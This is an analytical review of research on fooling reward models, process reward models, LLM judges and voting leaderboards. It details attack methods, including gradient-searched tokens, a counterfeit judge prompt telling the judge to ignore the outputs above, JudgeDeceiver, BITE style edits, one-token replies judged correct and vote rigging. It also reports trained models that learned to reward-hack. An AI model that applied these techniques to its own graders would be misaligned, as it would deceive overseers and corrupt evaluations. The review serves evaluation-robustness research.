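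The same researchers found no sign of heavy tails in Starling's scores for 16,000 Llama 2 responses. The results for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. Samples of this size provide little evidence about rarer text, but the results suggest that the theorem's worst case doesn't describe ordinary training against that reward model.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty slows training and that recent recipes drop it when fixed rules check the answers. They warn that dropping it when a reward model or an LLM judge scores the answers risks reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also says the penalty helps significantly against reward hacking but restricts what the model can learn.

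Even without the penalty, an ordinary chatbot wouldn't produce gibberish straight away, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model sometimes writes, and a chatbot almost never writes long strings of unrelated tokens. The fixed mapping gets around this by turning every response into gibberish from the first step. The attack shows that high-scoring gibberish exists and can be found using scores alone, but not how often training would find it without the mapping.

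### When the reward model scores each step

Process reward models check the reasoning as well as the result, so they might seem harder to fool. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three that score mathematical reasoning from 0 to 1: Skywork's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model. Following each model's design, they used the last step's score as the overall score for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen.

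They first edited existing solutions without any search. The table shows the average change in the overall score for the two larger models.

| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
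| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models correctly ignored changes in wording, but neither reliably caught corrupted logic, and Skywork barely reacted to unfounded assumptions. But some of those assumptions may have been harmless. In the paper's example, the added text includes an assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation then continues as before.

The paper's account of the unrelated questions is inconsistent. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with a typical drop of about 0.8, and Qwen largely misses it. But the averages in the table show a larger drop for Qwen. The claim that the two models have opposite blind spots therefore needs better evidence.

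### Optimised tokens against process reward models

Next, Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult US mathematics competition. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 competition. The table shows the results with 100 tokens.

| Process reward model | 2024 solutions (used in the search) | 2025 solutions (new) |
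|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The attack worked well on the smallest model, barely on the larger Skywork model and not at all on Qwen. The tokens that worked on the smallest model were mostly formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore". Both would fit into a normal solution much better than gibberish.

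Qwen's resistance may come partly from taking the lowest step score as the solution's score, which text added at the end can't raise. The researchers therefore had to put the tokens before the solution, where they could affect every step's score.

The Qwen result is also weak evidence of robustness, because the search lowered the score on the solutions it was optimizing, and a better search might raise it. Each set had only eight solutions, so even the successful result needs a larger test.

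### Training against a process reward model

Finally, the researchers used the process reward models for ordinary training, without trying to attack them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot on the AIME 2024 problems, with their scores as the only reward. In a run with Qwen's process reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to 0%. In a run with Skywork 1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

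The paper summarises these runs as reaching rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but only the Qwen run clearly passed 0.9, and the 3–4% accuracy comes from the Skywork run. AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, so low accuracy alone proves little. The important finding is that the reward rose so much without a matching rise in accuracy.

With Qwen's scorer, the chatbot learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A response's score is the lowest score among its steps, which makes it hard to hide an error behind added text. But this response has only one step, and that step contains no mistake, so the response gets a perfect score even though it doesn't attempt the problem.

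*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse. Around iteration 30, a model trained against a conventional process reward model began to give empty or extremely short answers, which still scored highly. Its KL divergence from the original model rose sharply at the same time, so a developer could have noticed the failure by monitoring KL divergence or response length, without checking any answers.

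The Skywork run is harder to diagnose because the chatbot wrote elaborate solutions that looked like real attempts. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Wording accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% may reflect better reasoning or other features that rephrasing preserves, such as the number of steps.

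Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller model is similar, a robustness test on ordinary solutions would have shown almost no dependence on wording. The dependence appeared only after training pushed the chatbot towards the wording that the scorer rewards.

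## How are LLM judges fooled?

An LLM judge reads the answer it grades as part of its own prompt, so an attacker can include text in the answer that is meant to influence the judge. The strongest judges of 2026 usually ignore explicit instructions in the answer, but invented citations and changes of tone still reverse many of their verdicts.

### Instructions and content in one text

Only conventions such as headings, quotation marks and special tokens separate the answer from the grading instructions. If an answer imitates those conventions, the judge may treat what follows as a new part of the prompt.

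In *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B grade about 1,500 student essays for each prompt template, with instructions to write an analysis before giving the grade. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the grade from the model's internal signals halfway through its layers. Predictions based on the signals at the end of the essay, before the judge had written any analysis, correlated with the final grades at 0.8 to 0.9.

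That correlation could mean only that the signals carry information about the essay's quality that the analysis later uses. So the researchers searched for 20-token endings that push the signals in the high-grade direction. These endings raised the grades and also worked on other models, including Google's Gemini. Yamamura and Ganguli traced the effect of one especially important "magic word" to the chat templates that developers use in fine-tuning, and a minor change to the template greatly reduced that effect. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before grading therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation decides the grade.

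### Universal phrases

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for short phrases that would raise the score of any text. Their search builds a phrase one word at a time, trying every word in an English word list and keeping the one that raises the average score most. They ran it against FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, using only 40 summaries or 24 chatbot replies, and tested the phrases on other texts.

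The table shows the effect of four-word phrases, with a separate phrase for each entry.

| Quality judged | Score out of 5 | Average chance of winning a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50% → 57.1% |
| Chatbot replies, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50% → 53.9% |
| Chatbot replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50% → 54.1% |

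Raina and colleagues found that adding a four-word phrase was enough to put nearly any text in first place when the judge gave absolute scores, but made little difference when the judge compared two texts. They suggest that comparison is more robust because the phrase has to work whatever the other text is.

Comparison may also have been harder to fool because FlanT5-xl was a better judge when it compared texts than when it scored them. Its overall rankings of summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with human rankings when it compared and 0.25 when it scored. But for the continuity of chatbot replies, the two correlations were almost equal (0.435 and 0.432), and comparison was still much harder to fool.

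The phrases for absolute scoring also worked on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, though less well when the more powerful models judged overall quality. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to the shorter phrases, possibly because the longer ones had started to fit quirks of FlanT5-xl.

### Optimised injections

JudgeDeceiver, another attack from 2024, targets a particular verdict instead of a higher score. The attacker has the judge's weights and uses gradients to find text that makes the judge choose the answer containing it. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a search that minimises three loss terms together. One makes the verdict the attacker wants more likely, another puts extra weight on the token that names the winner, and the third keeps the inserted text from looking too unnatural.

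JudgeDeceiver tries to control the first tokens of a judge's reply, so its success depends on what the judge writes first. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) ran it for 600 steps against three small judges. The attack gained 1.0 points on Llama 3 8B, 2.0 on Qwen3 8B and nothing on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

That zero does not prove the DeepSeek model is robust, because the paper's own attack, BITE, which edits an answer's style, gained 2.0 points on the same model. The paper states that BITE outperforms JudgeDeceiver even at the full 600 steps, but JudgeDeceiver was slightly ahead on Qwen3 8B, at 2.00 to 1.91.

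### A constant reply that topped the benchmarks

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a "null model" can score by giving the same reply to every question. The attacker can query the judge, a version of GPT-4, but can't see the benchmark's questions.

They first tried persuasive replies written by ChatGPT, such as claims that the response meets every criterion. On AlpacaEval 2.0, these won less than 1% of comparisons. The reply that worked instead counterfeits the judge's own prompt:

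1. It closes the field that should contain the answer and tells the judge to ignore the outputs above.
2. It adds a fake question that asks for no output, followed by two empty answers under the usual headings.
3. If the judge takes this for the real comparison, it sees two identical answers. GPT-4 tends to pick the first one in that case, so the reply puts the attacker's label there.

When the benchmark presents the answers in the other order, the fake section replaces the competitor's answer with an empty one.

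The researchers then added a prefix of mostly meaningless tokens and improved it by random search, making random changes and keeping those that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. For AlpacaEval, the search used 10 public instructions and 384 steps.

| Benchmark | Counterfeit prompt alone | With searched prefix | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
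| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Most of the attack's success came from knowing the format of the prompt. A string found by search, without the counterfeit structure, was ineffective on AlpacaEval. The length adjustment, meant to stop models from winning with long answers, added almost 10 points to the final win rate because the reply is so short.

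### Empty answers that judges mark correct

A judge can also accept an answer that contains no argument or instruction. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and replied YES or NO. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's replies contained only the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct.

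This run included the usual penalty for drifting from the original model (β = 0.01), but such a penalty does little to stop the model from producing a short stock phrase.

The researchers then tested ten such replies on five sets of questions. Some were only a blank space or punctuation mark, and others were openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." None contains an answer, so every YES is a false positive. The table leaves out the judges they retrained to resist these replies.

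| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any reply and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
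| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The averages combine very different rates. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty replies on a set of general questions but 28% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted a blank space 36% of the time and a comma 0.3% of the time. Neither the blank space nor the comma contains anything persuasive, so the wording of the openers can't be the whole cause.

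More texts that fool LLM judges are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to their English openers. One of the texts they found, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K problems.

### Why a larger judge can be worse

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate rose and fell as models got bigger. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts hardly agreed with people's. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

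Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. An experiment in which they removed the question from the prompt supports this. Qwen2.5 72B's average acceptance rate fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH, a set of harder school problems. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%. The idea doesn't fit every judge, because Llama 3 8B accepted 82% of the empty replies on AIME, whose problems are much too hard for it.

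The researchers also asked four judges to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. The table shows the average false-positive rate before and after.

| Judge | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | AIME (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88% → 96% | 79% → 81% | 54% → 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% → 88% | 22% → 52% | 4% → 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83% → 97% | 88% → 83% | 89% → 57% |
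| Llama 3 8B | 79% → 78% | 86% → 43% | 82% → 8% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the subject. But with step-by-step prompting, all four judges were fooled most often on the easiest problems and least often on the hardest. This would happen if the judge used its reasoning to solve the problem and answered YES whenever its own result matched the reference. In that case, more reasoning would help only if the judge used it to check the response.

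### Style edits chosen by trial and error

BITE, the attack in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, changes how an answer is presented and leaves its content mostly alone. It has eight possible edits: a cheerful tone, an invented book citation, redundant sentences, a claim that other evaluators rated the answer highly, an irrelevant aside, Markdown formatting, a JSON layout and an emoji. A small language model makes the edits.

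BITE can query the judge up to 25 times per question. In each round, it edits one of the three best answers so far, submits the result to the judge, and keeps it if it ranks among the best three, so edits can build on one another.

To choose the edit, BITE uses LinUCB, a relative of the UCB rule for comparing generators. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each edit's predicted gain, but the prediction also depends on the text. If x is the embedding of the question and the current answer, BITE picks the edit b with the largest value of

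x·θ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

where θ_b holds the estimated effect of the edit, A_b records the texts on which BITE has already tried it, and α sets how much BITE explores.

All the answers in one run address the same question, so their embeddings should be similar. If x had length 1 and never changed, an edit with n tries and an average gain of r would get a value of

nr/(n + 1) + α/√(n + 1)

With α = 1, an edit that has gained 0.4 points on average over three tries gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. An edit that BITE hasn't tried yet gets 1, so BITE tries it next. Since 25 queries allow only about three tries per edit, BITE collects little data on which edits raise a judge's score.

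Yang and colleagues tested the BITE attack on five judges. The average gain ranged from 1.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 2.0 for Qwen3 235B. On AlpacaEval, with grades from 1 to 9, the average grade rose from 6.4 to 8.5. An attack counted as successful if it raised a grade by at least one point or reversed a comparison, and at least 65% of attacks succeeded in every setting. Gains were less consistent when the judges graded machine learning papers, at about 2 points for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.2 to 0.5 for the other three.

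Some of the edits go beyond style. The invented citation adds a false source, and GPT-5 rated its similarity to the original at only 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1. The claim about other evaluators is a message to the judge, much like a prompt injection. Other edits may make an answer easier to read, so a higher grade isn't necessarily a mistake. The study has no gold score to show which higher grades are mistakes.

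### How much the adaptive choice adds

BITE achieved larger gains than five older injection attacks, but each of those had only one attempt per answer. A fairer comparison keeps the 25 queries and the pool of three answers but picks the edits at random. The table gives success rates on questions with objective answers. "Repeated rewriting" uses the same procedure but only rewrites the answer for clarity and fluency.

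| Test | One rewrite | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, grades | 64.1% | 78.3% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| AlpacaEval, comparisons | 32.7% | 49.5% | 64.7% | 69.5% |
| Arena-Hard, grades | 70.2% | 86.5% | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| Arena-Hard, comparisons | 54.0% | 69.6% | 69.3% | 76.9% |

Edits chosen at random from the list achieved between 87% and 97% of BITE's average gain in these four tests. The adaptive rule helps, but most of the effect comes from the list of edits and from keeping the best results. The researchers built the list from biases that earlier studies had found in judges, so even an edit chosen at random from it is far from an arbitrary change to the text.

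The paper also reports that BITE's final answers won or tied against those from random edits 91% of the time, with an average difference of only 0.105. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that means roughly 20% wins, 9% losses and 71% ties, so the answers from random edits also won or tied about 80% of the time.

### What rescoring the unchanged answer would show

BITE reports the best score from up to 25 rounds and counts any score strictly higher than the original as a success. If a judge's scores vary between readings of the same text, an unedited response can also count as a success.

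Suppose a judge gives an answer a 6 on 96% of readings, a 5 on 2% and a 7 on 2%. If an attacker resubmits the same answer 25 times, at least one of the new grades will be higher than the original grade about 40% of the time. If the 5 and the 7 each come up 10% of the time, this apparent success rate is 84%. Counting only gains of at least one point doesn't lower these rates when grades are whole numbers.

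The average gain is harder to explain by luck in the readings. In these two examples, the best of 25 readings is on average only 0.4 and 0.9 points above the original, while BITE gained 2.9 and 3.8 points in the two grading tests in the table. Repeated rewriting also keeps the best of 25 readings from the same judges, and BITE beat it by 1.0 and 0.8 points. Luck probably inflates both results by a similar amount, so at least that difference likely comes from the edits.

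The BITE paper doesn't report two simple controls that would settle whether variability in the judges' scores explains its results. Scoring the unchanged answer 25 more times would show how often variability alone counts as success. Scoring the final answer several more times would remove the advantage of a single score that was high by chance. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that judges' verdicts stay stable when someone repeats the evaluation, which suggests that variability may be small, but it didn't test BITE's judges on BITE's grading scale. The same study found that verdicts often reverse when someone challenges the judge in conversation, especially by claiming authority.

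Variability in scores also matters for the claim that attacks transfer poorly. Answers that had fooled one judge usually had a low success rate on another. The researchers attribute this to differences in which features raise each judge's scores. Their evidence includes the effect of extra special characters, which raise scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B but lower them from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. However, an answer that fooled the first judge only because its score was high by chance would also fail to transfer. The 100% success rate on the original judge is not a valid baseline, because it counts only attacks that had already succeeded there.

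### Judges built from 2026 models

Newer judges are much better at ignoring crude instructions. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) added a note to the wrong answer in 300 comparisons, saying that someone had checked it against the reference solution and it deserved the better rating. The table shows how many correct verdicts became wrong. It includes decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options in a single pass without writing text.

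| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| 14 decision models | 0–49% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, without reasoning | 77.3% |

The note backfired when Haiku was the judge, raising its accuracy from 75% to 88%. Haiku apparently treated the note as a sign of a bad answer, so someone who could attach one to a rival's answer might get that answer marked down.

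These low rates might not hold with a different prompt or note. The prompt told every judge to ignore claims about grading, and such wording can affect the results a lot. Al Masoud and colleagues describe RobustJudge, a test of 15 attacks on 12 models in which the choice of prompt template changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The note was also fixed, and an attacker who searches for a better one, as Zheng and colleagues did against GPT-4, might succeed more often.

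General ability seems to help more than size alone. Among three decision models from the Kev family, the share of correct verdicts that the note reversed rose with size when the model chose between two answers, from 23% at 0.8 billion parameters to 32% at 4 billion and 36% at 9 billion. When the model checked each answer against a list of criteria, the share fell with size, from 42% to 24% to 16%.

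The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes judges harder to fool. GPT-5.6 did slightly better with reasoning, but only by about three verdicts. *SLMJury* (2026) gave small judges adversarial personas in their instructions. When Qwen3 14B had almost no room to reason, its accuracy moved by only 0.08 percentage points across six personas. Phi-4-mini, a weaker judge, fell from 88% to 76% under a "strict" persona when it could reason at length, because its reasoning cast doubt on correct answers. BITE also worked on reasoning judges, gaining 1.9 points on DeepSeek-R1 and 1.4 on o3-mini, compared with 1.3 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason first.

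Style remains a weakness even for the strongest judges. Subramanian found that fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes its verdict, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58% and 91% of verdicts. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 checked the rewrites, and the results barely changed when Subramanian kept only those that both models considered equivalent in content. People might also prefer a calm answer to an angry one, but the judges were instructed to put correctness first.

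Length had less influence. Making the worse answer longer changed at most 6% of verdicts in direct comparisons. But on RM-Bench, another test of evaluators, the judges' accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

Subramanian ran each of these judges only once, so ordinary variation may explain a few of the changed verdicts, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, the two judges with reasoning changed only 1.4% to 2.6% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

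## How few judgements must change to reorder a leaderboard?

When two models have nearly equal scores, changing a handful of votes out of tens of thousands can swap their ranks. In one set of 57,477 human votes, removing two changed which model ranked first. Moving a model up several places with fake votes usually takes hundreds or thousands of them.

### From votes to a ranking

Many leaderboards score models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all their votes at once. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

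Suppose voters compare each pair of three models 100 times. A beats B by 51 to 49, A beats C by 69 to 31, and B beats C by 70 to 30. That gives A 120 wins, B 119 and C 61. Because every pair was compared equally often, the ranking follows total wins, so A comes first. With C's score fixed at 0, A scores about 0.83 and B about 0.82.

| Change to the votes | Smallest number that puts B first |
|---|---|
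| Flip A's wins over B | 1 |
| Remove A's wins over B | 2 |
| Add wins for B over A | 2 |
| Flip C's wins over B | 2 |
| Remove C's wins over B | 2 |
| Add wins for B over C | 4 |

The last three changes work without altering any of A's comparisons, because B's results against C are part of the evidence for B's strength.

As with a reward model's training labels, a vote counts for more if the fitted scores made it unlikely. The scores give B about a 69% chance of beating C, so removing one of B's losses to C counts for about 0.7, while adding another win over C counts for only 0.3.

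A's lead of 0.014 is also tiny compared with its standard error of about 0.17, so a new set of 300 votes from the same voters would put B first nearly half the time.

### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes that most affect the rankings on Chatbot Arena, the text leaderboard run by Arena. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes and fits the scores again. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse the ranking.

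Removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. (The paper is inconsistent about which version was first.) In both votes, a user had preferred an answer from a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B or StripedHyena-Nous-7B. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times. Changing which models were in the top five required removing three votes, and changing which were in the top three required removing 29.

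As a control, they removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, in each of 100 runs. The top model changed in 23 of them. When they removed only 0.1%, about 57 votes, it changed in 3% of runs, whereas removing two chosen votes was enough to change it.

The control also shows that the top two models were nearly tied. Removing a random 1% of votes typically shifts a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error. If that changed the leader 23% of the time, the lead was only about 7% of its standard error, which is too small to establish which model was better. When the researchers left out the second-placed model, it took 38 votes to change the leader.

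### Removing, flipping and adding comparisons

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended this method to flipped and added votes. For a comparison between two models, they estimate the effect of adding a vote on the gap of interest as

(y − p) × gᵀH⁻¹x

Here y is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and p is the predicted chance of a win. The vector x marks the two models in the comparison, g marks the two models whose gap matters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Removing a vote has the opposite effect. Flipping a vote changes y by a full 1, so flips usually have a larger effect than removals. The method ranks the possible changes by estimated effect, applies the best ones and refits the scores.

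The table shows how many changes replaced the leader in each of the seven datasets. "None" means the search failed within a budget of 5% of the comparisons.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Remove | Flip | Add, favourite wins | Add, attacker picks winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 22 | 21 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | None | None |
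| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | None | None |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | None | None |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 | 77 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 3 | None | 9 |

Adding nine votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, even when the higher-rated model won every added vote. An attacker, or an operator who chooses which pairs to show, could therefore affect the order without any surprising votes. A third kind of addition, which weights each result by its probability, needed a similar number of votes.

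Each count is enough to reorder the leaderboard but may not be the minimum. Huang and colleagues needed only two removals on the same Chatbot Arena votes, and 18 rather than 179 on WebDev Arena. In the other six datasets, reordering took 1.5 to 2 times as many removals as flips, as expected from the formula. On WebDev Arena it took 15 times as many, which suggests that the search for removals went wrong there.

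The "none" entries for additions also seem to overstate robustness, because the method appears to add each possible result at most once, and MT-Bench's six models allow only 30 different results. An attacker could add the most useful result repeatedly.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues report a random control for changes to the whole ranking, but not for changing the leader. They measured agreement with the original order by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. On Chatbot Arena, flipping 30 chosen judgements lowered τ to about 0.985, and removing 30 chosen judgements lowered it to about 0.994. With 64 models, these values correspond to about 15 and 6 reversed pairs. The same number of random changes left τ close to 1.

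The effects are much larger in small datasets. In the tennis data, flipping the results of 30 chosen matches brought τ close to 0, though that is more than a tenth of the matches.

Removing a whole model can also reorder the others. Removing the most influential model on Chatbot Arena, and the 6.2% of votes involving it, changed the ranks of 28 others, one by ten places. The paper doesn't compare this with removing 6.2% of votes at random. Its summary scores for each dataset are less useful, because the part that measures how easily the leader changes doesn't match the counts above for five of the seven datasets.

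### Rankings from people and from LLM judges

On Chatbot Arena, overturning the ranking from LLM judges took about twice as many changes as overturning the ranking from human votes. On MT-Bench, the ranking from LLM judges was easier to overturn. Huang and colleagues changed its leader by removing 1.67% of the verdicts (40 of 2,400), while changing the leader in the experts' ranking required removing 2.74% of the votes. They conclude that neither source is consistently more fragile.

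This comparison is weak evidence about which evaluator is better. The number of changes needed depends mostly on how far apart the leading models are. Even a ranking based on NBA results, which don't depend on anyone's taste, can be altered by flipping 15 of them. A judge that strongly favours long answers could put a wide gap between two equally good models, which would make the incorrect ranking hard to overturn.

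### Rigging the votes

Removing votes is a way to test a leaderboard, but an outside attacker usually has to add them. Because the models are anonymous during voting, the attacker must first work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a simple word-count classifier, built for about $440, that recognised a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most models.

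The same researchers then simulated an attacker on about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127, and moving a model from 129th to 125th took 381. The target model appears in about one of every 65 pairs, so the attacker needed about 45,000 prompts to cast those 696 votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoided most of the wait for the target model to appear by voting on every pair. A vote between two other models can still help the target, as in the three-model example. With 20,000 new votes, about 1.2% of the existing total, this method raised targets about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target. Even when the target never appeared, it rose five or six places.

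In the control, about 27,000 ordinary votes moved one model, Phi-3-small, up one place, while rigging moved it up 15. According to the paper's abstract, hundreds of votes are enough to improve a ranking, but the ten-place gains took 20,000. In the stress tests, the target started at about 92nd of 129 models, so those results are weak evidence about models at the top of the leaderboard.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that many models in a newer set of more than 100,000 votes could gain two or three places with fewer than 2% of the votes. The largest gain was 20 places, with a limit of 10,000 votes.

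Fleisig and colleagues also describe two attacks that need no dishonest votes. An attacker can write prompts in a language that the target handles unusually well, or enter copies of a model that the target beats more often than the target's rivals do. In the three-model example, adding two copies of C with the same results would put B ahead of A by 259 wins to 258. On the real data, ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted one target from 19th to 4th, though gains of one to seven places were more typical.

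All these rigging results come from simulations on stored votes. The two 2025 teams warned Chatbot Arena in August and September 2024. The operator said then that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. It already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding CAPTCHAs and logins.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, require at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. Arena also reweights votes because some models are shown more often than others, but this doesn't correct for dishonest votes. It publishes its ranking code and some of its data, which lets outsiders audit the leaderboard but also lets attackers test attacks in advance.

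### What confidence intervals capture and what they miss

A leaderboard's order can be wrong because of sampling error, systematic evaluator bias or deliberate manipulation. Confidence intervals measure only sampling error, which is how much the scores would vary if the operator collected a new set of votes in the same way.

Chatbot Arena estimates these intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the votes at random and refitting the scores. It ranks a model below another only if their intervals don't overlap, so several models can share first place. Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to change which models ranked first under this rule, compared with two to change which model had the highest score.

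Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake its neighbour with no overlap between their intervals. This took 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, the number of removals needed rose from 2 to 19. They chose the easiest boundary in each dataset, so other positions should be harder to change.

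A statistically significant lead can still depend on a small share of the votes. In the three-model example, a lead of about 0.33 for A would be just significant at the usual 95% level, and flipping about 12 of the 300 votes (4%) would reverse it. With 100 times as many votes, a lead that was just significant would take about 117 flips to reverse, or 0.4% of the votes. The number of flips needed grows with the square root of the number of votes, so the share needed shrinks as votes are added.

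Some newer methods report a range of possible ranks for each model instead of a single rank. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) leaves two models unordered if the data can't separate them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) builds ranges that hold for all models at once, even when LLM judges supplement the human votes.

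Ordinary bootstrap intervals also assume that votes are independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that Arena's data don't identify voters, so one person may have cast several votes. If each person cast ten votes, and any two votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the true intervals would be about 38% wider than the reported ones.

More votes don't fix a systematic bias. Suppose the three-model example had 30,000 votes, and an LLM judge's bias toward a certain style added 0.1 to B's score. B would then lead by about 0.09 with a standard error of 0.017, and the confidence interval for that lead would exclude zero even though the order is wrong.

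Selecting the highest of several scores can turn sampling error into bias. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this happened on Chatbot Arena because some companies privately tested several variants of a model and published only the best result. If ten variants are equally good, the highest of their scores will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, and its confidence interval won't show this.

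In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena, then called LMArena, promised improvements but disputed some of the paper's factual claims. For example, it put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9%, not the paper's 8.8%. Under Arena's 2026 rules, companies can still test several variants before release, but the published model's score is marked as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Those votes are not inflated by the luck that can help a variant score highest in testing.

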